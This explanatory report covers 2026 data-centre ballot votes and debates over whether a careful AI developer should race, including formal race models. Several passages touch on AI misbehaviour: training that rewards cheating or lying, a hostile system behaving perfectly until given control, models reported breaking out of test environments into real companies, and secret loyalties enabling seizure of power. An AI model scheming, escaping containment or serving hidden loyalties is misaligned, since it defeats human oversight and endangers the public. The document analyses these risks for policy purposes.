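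Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped them. The exit polls fit that claim but can't confirm it. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but they would have done so even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed having one in their community. Most Republican voters also told CBS News in November that they opposed having one in their community, but they still voted Republican.

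Individual politicians' results don't settle it either. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were "boosters" of the technology. The article doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that was also about 87%, supporting AI didn't hurt Republicans' chances. Only two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, which is 40%, although Newsweek prints 60%.

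In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt existed "in name only", promised a moratorium, and won the election. Voters may not have believed Abbott's change of mind, or they may have voted on other issues, so his defeat is weaker evidence of public opinion's influence than his reversal, which he made before anyone had voted. However, the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits after the halt was announced, and Texas then shut down its automatic system for granting them.

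Campaigners on the winning side offer more confident explanations. The president of the League of Conservation Voters says that Senator Jon Husted lost his seat in Ohio because of tax breaks for data centres. He may be right, but he has an incentive to tell future candidates so, and he cites no comparison with a similar race where data centres were not an issue.

### Local votes on data centres

Local ballot measures are a better test, because voters decide a single question with no party's name beside it. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ slightly, and Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* gives 43 out of 44, but the industry lost nearly everywhere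 by either count.

In Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had planned a $2 billion data centre, more than 78% voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That is close to the 76% who told NBC News they would oppose one in their own community, so people vote on this issue much as they answer pollsters.

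The towns that voted were not a random sample, though. Residents of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, had already fought a $900 million data centre project when they began collecting signatures. They qualified for the ballot with 229 signatures, 17 more than they needed. A town where nobody had proposed a data centre would have had little reason to vote, and its residents might care less about the result.

These votes changed local law, but often less than the headlines suggest. The title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) claims that all ten states voted for bans, but the article lists at least six localities that specifically banned construction and includes Harwood, which voted the other way. Several measures apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. A stricter one in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres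 that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. State law may protect projects that already have approval, and their owners could profit because new limits make it harder for competitors to build.

It is harder to say how much of this opposition comes from fear of AI. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centres, while those who think it will help society are more open to having one. But Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, said that people on their doorsteps kept bringing up utility bills, according to a Capital B story republished by Mother Jones. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, a larger rise than chance would normally produce. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives didn't rise over the same months, so growing pessimism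 about AI probably didn't cause the increase.

The limits on electricity may slow the industry a little by making computing power scarcer, but they don't require anyone to test an AI model before releasing it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted a binding requirement for such testing. Two days after the polling ended, the White House settled for voluntary promises from the companies.

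## The arguments over whether it matters who leads

Voluntary promises are only as reliable as the companies that make them, which is one reason to want a careful company in the lead. The fullest versions of this argument are in OpenAI's charter (2018), Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. When he published the playbook, his wife was Anthropic's president and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, as he disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Karnofsky all had something to gain from the conclusion, so each step of the argument deserves a close look.

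### The case for a careful developer

The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway, whether or not any one developer takes part.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are.
3. Safety comes in degrees, so extra care lowers the risk even if it can't remove it.
4. A developer at the front can do safety research that others can't, and can influence both its rivals and the rules.

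If all four are true, a careful developer may do more good by competing than by staying out.

Anthropic based its forecast of powerful AI on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. But the argument also depends on AI arriving at about the same time without the careful developer. Karnofsky defended this claim in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025. His estimate, which is one insider's judgment and not based on measurement, is that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, because others would take the investment and much of the talent.

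A model could be more or less safe depending on how carefully its developer trains it. Developers reward a model for good results, but sometimes accidentally reward it for cheating or lying. Karnofsky hopes that finding and removing such cases will make a model less inclined to scheme against people. A developer who looks less carefully will miss more of these cases.

Anthropic gave several reasons why safety researchers need the most capable models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also don't work on weak models. For example, researchers can't test whether a debate between two AI systems helps a human judge find the truth if neither system can argue well. And if advanced models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need such models to prove it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI similarly credited its best safety work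 to its most capable models.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for founding another frontier developer, because existing developers could give outsiders access. Anthropic replied that ordinary customer access isn't enough, since researchers also need to retrain models and examine their inner workings. Existing developers could let outsiders do that too, but no outsider can require them to.

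Karnofsky described three ways a careful developer could influence other developers. It could make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. His example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It could also attract researchers who care about safety, so that rivals have to improve their own practices to compete for staff. Finally, it could publish its findings about how its models behave, which would help governments and the public even if no rival changed anything.

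In Karnofsky's playbook, a developer with a lead of several months would use that time to put early human-level AI systems to work on safety research before anyone caught up. Karnofsky also suggests that a careful developer can avoid speeding up the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals have released. Anthropic did something like this with its first Claude model, which it trained in spring 2022 and kept from the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A developer that follows both suggestions has to build better models than its rivals and keep them private, so it loses sales.

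OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that wants a careful developer to lead, even if it is a rival, should be willing to make this promise. But the charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, and a company that considers itself the most careful may never judge that one does.

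The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't repeat the promise (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Instead, Altman (2026, *Our principles*) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company hadn't openly withdrawn the promise.

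### The claim as a sum

The four premises don't show that competing does more good than harm. That depends on how large the effects are:

benefit = (change in the chance that the careful developer leads × difference in disaster risk between it and its rival) − risk added by speeding everyone up

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if the careful developer leads and 30% if its rival does. By investing heavily, the careful developer raises its chance of leading from 30% to 40%. This lowers the overall risk by 10% of 10 points, or 1 point, from 27% to 26%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds 2 points of risk whoever leads, the total rises to 28%, and the careful developer's investment has made disaster slightly more likely even though it is more careful than its rival.

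The gain is small because it is the product of two fractions, the increase in the careful developer's chance of leading and its safety advantage over its rival. If one stayed the same, the other would have to exceed 20 points for the gain to outweigh 2 points of added risk.

A careful developer can reduce the overall risk by influencing its rivals. Suppose the rival copies some of the careful developer's methods and its risk falls from 30% to 27%. The overall risk is then 24.2%, or 26.2% with the 2 added points, down from the original 27%. Most of that improvement comes from the copying, which also narrows the gap in risk between the two developers from 10 points to 7, so the more the rival copies, the less it matters who leads. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that working out measures for other companies to adopt was what excited him most about being at Anthropic. A developer may need to be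 near the front to have this influence, but it doesn't need to be first.

The calculation also assumes that the contest ends when somebody wins. If both developers eventually build the system, and each has an independent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that both avoid one is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The overall risk is therefore 44%, whichever goes first. Leading then makes a difference only if the leader uses its lead to make the second system less dangerous, for example by sharing its methods, defending against that system or persuading a government to set rules.

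Karnofsky expects well-behaved AI systems to contain the badly behaved ones if they have most of the resources, much as police usually contain criminals who follow fewer rules. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that the worst frontier system might decide the outcome. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one developer with weak safeguards. Karnofsky accepted that biological weapons might favour the attacker, but didn't see why that should be true in general. For misuse of this kind, the least careful developer with a capable enough model may matter more than the leader.

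### Objections to the case

The most direct objection is that a new developer fuels the race it hopes to make safer. Anthropic itself began when OpenAI employees worried about safety left to start their own company, according to CNN's report on WHDH, *'Gambling with our lives'*. Wiblin pointed out that in the early years the leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed anxious about AGI. If one of them had slowed down then, the others might have felt able to do the same.

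Karnofsky disagrees with the many people who see today's AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by pressing on. He believes that too many developers don't want to hold back at all, because they dismiss the danger or accept it. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, these developers would celebrate and recruit more easily. He accepts that a withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed progress more, but doubts that people would have used the extra time well.

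That reply is about leaving the race now, so it doesn't show that joining it in 2021 did no harm. Evidence from 2026 also suggests that more people in the industry want to slow down than Karnofsky's account implies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Amodei was among those who asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Still, a letter signed mostly by employees can't show what the head of every company would do, and Karnofsky had specifically doubted that Musk, Zuckerberg or developers in China secretly wished to slow down. How much one more competitor speeds up the others is a question for formal models of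 a race.

Another objection is that good intentions erode. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. The argument for a careful leader can make this worse, because a developer that must stay at the front to do good can justify almost any shortcut that keeps it there. Karnofsky acknowledged in the playbook that until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten humanity, a company can always say it must move fast and raise money now to do good later.

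In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. That may be true, but the same argument would apply at almost any level of danger, so a company can't use it to decide when to stop.

Karnofsky, stressing that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic, said he would want to stop development if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause might achieve, such as prompting regulation or persuading other companies to stop. But the signs may usually be unclear. Karnofsky observed that a hostile system's best strategy would be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything.

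In reply to the worry about erosion, Karnofsky argues that a careful employer can spend more on safety and still compete if talented researchers prefer to work there. But when Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might eventually consume all of Anthropic's resources, Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility".

Critics also object that safety research makes dangerous work look respectable. A large safety team may reassure recruits, customers and lawmakers about a project they would otherwise oppose. The research can also make products easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people have rated highly. This makes a chatbot less likely to be abusive and more pleasant to use. Anthropic noted the dispute over whether this was "really" safety research and argued that it was, partly because later safety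 methods depended on it. Both sides could be right, since a technique can reduce harm in today's models and help finance the next ones.

Anthropic's other defence is that its research could expose the danger. In 2023, the company said that if AI cannot be made safe, its role would be to provide the evidence and raise the alarm. But it also warned that the worst situations might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Before then, its research could therefore give people false reassurance.

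Finally, nobody has a reliable way to verify which developer is careful. The playbook says that anyone who helps a developer stay in the race needs to judge its leaders well, and that there is no failsafe way to do this. Two years later, Karnofsky advised people to compare a company's whole record with its rivals' and not to rely on any single promise or governance mechanism. He said that he knows Anthropic's founders extremely well, and that people without such knowledge can simply choose not to trust any AI company. This is reasonable advice for one person deciding where to work, but it doesn't help a government decide which company should lead, and most of the public knows too little about the companies to compare them.

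Misjudging which developer is more careful can increase the risk by helping the more dangerous one. If there is a 70% chance that you have picked the safer of two developers, and the risk is 10 percentage points lower when the safer one leads, the expected benefit of your favourite leading is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 points. Raising your favourite's chance of leading by 10 points then lowers the overall risk by only 0.4 of a point, and any risk added by speeding up the race would reduce that benefit.

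### If nobody can control such systems

The case also fails if a careful developer would be almost as likely as a careless one to lose control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, developers train AI systems rather than design them part by part, so they can't choose what a system ends up wanting. A superintelligence would pursue its own aims at humanity's expense, and people couldn't stop it, whoever had built it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt and don't support any contender.

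In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a similar demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement makes no exception for careful developers. People could sign it without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, because not knowing whether anyone can control such a system is enough reason to want proof first.

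In September 2026, people inside the industry gave similar warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from present models low but worried about AI systems that design ever more capable successors.

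Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He also noted that models from more than one developer had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies, which suggests a problem that goes beyond one company's culture.

Not all of these warnings support the view that it doesn't matter who builds AI. Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well. He thinks the difference does little good, because Anthropic's staff are racing in the belief that nobody else will act responsibly. A risk of 10% or 20% also leaves room for one developer to do better than another. The estimates are personal judgements, although Hubinger's isn't unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers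 in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

Anthropic's 2023 essay offers a way to sort out this disagreement by describing three possible situations. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly enough to prevent catastrophe. In the intermediate one, safety takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make such systems safe. The table adds invented figures to show how much leadership would matter in each.

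| Situation | Disaster risk if the careful developer leads | Disaster risk if its rival leads | Difference | Gain from a 10-point better chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 0.1 point |
| Intermediate | 15% | 35% | 20 points | 2 points |
| Pessimistic | 95% | 97% | 2 points | 0.2 point |

Leadership matters most in the intermediate situation, because extra effort there can change the outcome. Care makes less difference when the danger is so small that even a careless developer will probably avoid disaster, or so great that even a careful one probably won't. In the pessimistic situation, time is also far more valuable than a lead, because only a halt would help. Anthropic wrote that people must not build very advanced AI if safety is unsolvable, and that the company should act as though safety might be unsolvable until it has enough evidence otherwise.

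The usual reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that the world is probably in the intermediate situation and that risk varies with effort. Karnofsky has said that he tried hard to understand Yudkowsky's position and failed. As he reconstructs it, adding safety measures barely raises the chance of success until developers pass some critical threshold, when the chance jumps. The view makes sense if an AI system will ruthlessly pursue a single goal, because then even a slightly wrong goal would be fatal.

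Karnofsky doubts that AI systems will be like that. He distinguishes between a system that doesn't behave quite as its developers intended and one that schemes to take over the world. People have plenty of selfish and ugly desires, and most still do useful work without trying to take over. If early human-level AI systems have similarly mixed motives, developers could use them to do years' worth of safety research within months, before anyone builds a superintelligence. He puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly even, although he scores humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10.

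Amodei has also questioned whether AI systems must pursue one narrow goal, calling this a hidden assumption of the pessimists. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of his essay on the website LessWrong, one commenter replied that the pessimists have argued carefully for this conclusion. Another point made there is that a system with complex goals could still behave single-mindedly. The disagreement is about systems that don't exist yet. Today's models are some guide to them, but people on both sides accept that models may change as they grow more capable.

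Coxon's objection doesn't depend on settling this. In his resignation message, quoted in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble" that requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. Those who defend a careful developer's decision to compete compare it with staying out, whereas Coxon compares it with government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without one of these. The dispute therefore depends as much on whether either is politically feasible as on the technology. If either is, a developer can be right that competing is better than staying out and still be wrong to settle for it. If neither is, Coxon's alternative won't reduce the risk.

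### The danger of obedient systems

Some people worry more about what happens if developers succeed in building an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants, because it could give that owner enormous power. The sum above leaves out this danger unless "disaster" includes a small group taking permanent control. If it does, a careful developer's lead may lower one risk while raising another.

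In his 2026 principles, Altman described a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way. He favours the second and wants as many people as possible to have general AI. On his blog, he compared the pull of AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and concluded that nobody should have the ring.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman doesn't mention the possibility of a market with many competing providers. Under his plan, OpenAI can remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. A small firm that does its accounts with ChatGPT, for example, has access to AI, but OpenAI still decides which models the firm can use, what they cost and what they refuse to do. Altman also writes that AI companies shouldn't make the key decisions about AI alone,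 which goes further than access, but the principles don't specify which decisions OpenAI would give up.

Spreading powerful AI widely also makes it available to people who want to misuse it. Altman accepts that OpenAI may sometimes have to give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient. People will want a few careful gatekeepers if they mainly fear a terrorist with a capable model, but more gatekeepers or none at all if they mainly fear the gatekeepers themselves.

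### Whether democracies must lead

Governments and executives make a similar argument about countries. They say powerful AI would let an authoritarian state control its own people and threaten others, so democracies must develop it first. Amodei made a version of this argument in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and that democracies had no reason to help it during the years that mattered most. He also warned that democracies could abuse AI, and called for great caution with autonomous weapons and surveillance and for laws to protect civil liberties. Anthropic could gain commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

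The same calculation applies to countries as to companies. Withholding chips from China has an advantage over racing because it can lengthen the American lead without making American developers hurry. But it may also push China to build up its own chip industry faster, which would shrink that advantage.

Critics of the national argument can point to its use against regulation. WHDH reports that people in American politics often say any attempt to regulate AI amounts to surrendering to China, and that China faces no such limits. China does regulate AI, and since 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content. But it has resisted the stricter rules that might prevent the problems researchers warn about, so the claim is closer to the truth about rules that bear on loss of control.

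A democratic lead also does not by itself protect against a system that nobody can control. If an American developer builds one, the country's elections will not make it easier to stop. The lead helps only if the country uses it to slow down and work on safety, which is hard to do when politicians have justified the effort as a race against China.

### One Western project or several

If competition between companies is the problem and democracies should stay ahead, governments could merge the Western developers into a single project. The question would then be who controls the project rather than which company leads. The research organisation Forethought examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it presents as a rough research note.

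A merger would remove the race between Western companies, but Forethought thinks the benefit may be modest. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and a government could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

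The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it might try to hold the Western project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas might also slow the Western project. The United States might be less willing to pause if it had created the project to beat China.

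A single project could also either strengthen or weaken security. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without its developer's safeguards. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best security. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

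Forethought is more confident that a single project would raise the risk of concentrated power. The project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and no competitor to push it to sell its best systems widely. It would also work closely with the government, making the two less independent of each other. Someone inside could more easily build in secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions that make an AI system serve a particular person. In the extreme case, a small group could use such systems to seize permanent control of the country.

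Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power, but it stresses that the answer is very uncertain. Its guess also depends on how likely AI systems are to escape control. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from that cause below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept more concentrated power in return for a slower, safer race, if a merger would in fact slow the race.

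They also think that a project's design matters more than the number of projects. A government could limit a single project to the first stage of training and safety tests, and require it to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. If the government kept several projects, it could require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought hadn't seen a plan for a single project that seemed nearly strong enough, because it was unclear what would make the project respect its limits once it became so powerful.

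## What formal models of a race say about one careful developer

The informal case for a careful developer depends on how its rivals respond, which people on both sides of the argument have mostly had to guess. A formal model derives that response from stated assumptions. The modeller specifies what each developer wants, what it can choose and how its choices affect the danger, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. The result is no more reliable than the assumptions, but anyone can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

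### A race with one winner

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report later published in *AI & Society* (2016). In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, because the losers never finish.

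The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping a few precautions often changes who wins when μ is small, but seldom does when μ is large, because the teams are then usually far apart in skill.

The model also includes enmity, e, which is how much a team minds a rival's safe success. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works safely. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, while a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1.

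Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same safety s. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win takes the place of a rival's win, which is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

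In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if μ/(en) is more than 1.

In the paper's formula, the risk of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the level of safety the teams choose. The risk rises with the number of teams and their enmity (e), and falls as skill becomes more important (μ). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%, while three choose one-third and the risk is 67%. If the two teams minded each other's success only half as much (e = 0.5), both would choose complete safety.

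Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, their formulas give a risk of 50% when teams know nothing about capabilities, and 67% when each team knows either its own capability or everyone's. If every team knows everyone's, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead in capability over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. A team with the same motives therefore takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind than when it is far ahead, which supports the view that competition matters more than the leader's character.

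### Replacing a reckless team or adding a careful one

All the teams in this model have the same motives, so none is inherently more careful than the others. The simplest way to include a careful developer is to fix one team's safety at 1, whatever the others do. The results below are new calculations from the model's rules, not figures from the paper. They assume that μ = 1, that e = 1 and that the teams have no information about capabilities.

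Suppose first that the careful team replaces one of two racing teams. If the remaining racer chooses safety t, the careful team wins only if its capability is higher by more than 1 − t, which happens with probability t²/2. The racer's expected payoff is its safety multiplied by its chance of winning:

t × (1 − t²/2)

The payoff is greatest, at 0.54, when t is the square root of two-thirds, or about 0.82. It is 0.44 at t = 0.5 and 0.50 at t = 1. At the best t, the racer wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk of disaster is 2/3 × 0.18, or about 12%.

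Most of the fall from 50% to 12% comes from the racer taking more precautions, because it can do so and still usually beat such a slow opponent. If it had kept its safety at 0.5, it would have won 87.5% of the time and the risk would have been about 44%, so the careful team's wins account for only 6 of the 38 points. If the racer doesn't believe that its opponent is careful, it has no reason to add precautions, and most of the benefit disappears.

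If the careful team joins the two racers instead of replacing one, and both racers choose safety s, each racer wins with probability 1/2 − s³/6. Lowering safety by ε still raises a racer's chance of winning by ε, so in equilibrium s equals that probability, which makes s about 0.48. The careful team wins less than 4% of the time. The risk is the chance that a racer wins, 0.96, times one minus its safety, 0.52, or about 50%, the same as before the careful team joined.

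| Teams in the race | Safety each racing team chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 0.50 | 50% |
| One racing, one careful | 0.82 | 12% |
| Three racing | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two racing, one careful | 0.48 | 50% |

The two racers are still competing with each other, so a careful newcomer hardly changes their behaviour. The newcomer does much less harm than a reckless one would, but it brings no benefit. Making an existing developer careful therefore has a very different effect from founding a careful one. When employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic, OpenAI stayed in the race, so in this model they added a team.

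The table also gives some support to the case for staying in the race. If the careful team left a three-team race and a reckless one took its place, the risk would rise from 50% to 67%, but it would stay at 50% if nobody took its place. The case for staying therefore depends on whether a replacement would appear, as Holden Karnofsky's defence of working at Anthropic also assumes.

### Racing at a loss

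*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

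In the model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, the danger outweighs the prize, so the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains why in UChicago Harris (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

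In an example with invented numbers, AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 2 units, and otherwise the winner gains 1 unit. Winning is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2, so no firm would build AGI if the others held back. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −0.8, because the firm faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. The firms therefore race, although they would all prefer that nobody did.

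This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but still invest billions in it. A rule that binds every firm removes the reason to race without leaving any one firm behind. Asking for regulation doesn't prove that an executive is sincere, since a firm could also want rules that keep out smaller competitors.

The model is fairly encouraging for a single careful developer. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety before speed could have the same effect. Such a project would be an additional careful developer, and adding one achieved nothing in the example above, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim the benefit only for some environments.

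Giving each firm more money and computing power always brings AGI sooner. When there are few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms have enough for both speed and safety. A government that restricted every developer's computing power could therefore make a race between two or three of them more dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also identifies a "suicide region", the conditions in which rivals rush to deploy AGI even though its expected value is negative. A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger, so the danger doesn't deter the rivals.

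In another model by one of the same economists (Polborn 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity, even if some value winning less than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. Danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Whether more developers make a race more dangerous therefore depends on the model's assumptions.

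### When rivals can see each other slow down

The teams in the Oxford model choose their precautions once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines when two such firms would actually stop.

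In that model, both firms advance until they choose to stop, and neither can restart. Only development is dangerous, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has built without adding to the risk. Even a firm with no rival would take some risk, because up to a point the extra profit is worth it. Beyond a certain level of risk, each of the two firms wants to stop if and only if the other does.

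If each of two competing firms can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the technology passes a definite limit. A firm that reaches the limit can safely stop, because its rival will see this and do the same. If each firm finds out too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

The outcome also depends on trust when each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, two firms race to disaster even if both would have been willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. At these levels, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

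In September, the same economists published a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which two firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that this knowledge makes safe. Above that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

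The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of the safe level:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to the safe pace together, because racing is more profitable even when both do it.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

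In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome is possible. One firm has a small lead. If it races at once, its future profits are worth 0.345 on the model's scale. If it slows to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing throughout, they are worth 0.340. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, they are worth about 0.370 by the model's formulas. A careful leader is therefore better off slowing down only if it expects its rival to follow.

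Better safety research would change this result. If safety knowledge advanced at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.8. If the risk above the safe level is constant, the effective hazard would stay at 0.9, above the new cutoff, and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A careful developer might therefore achieve more by speeding up safety research that everyone can use than by slowing its own products. However, the model takes g as given and leaves out where safety knowledge comes from.

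Fudenberg and Koh also consider hidden capabilities. Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, so rivals see their progress only after a lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race until its rivals notice. With g at 0.5, a lag of six months would give it a lasting lead worth three months of full-speed development. In the intermediate range of danger, firms therefore keep to the safe pace only if the lag is short enough. An outside evaluator based at each company could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

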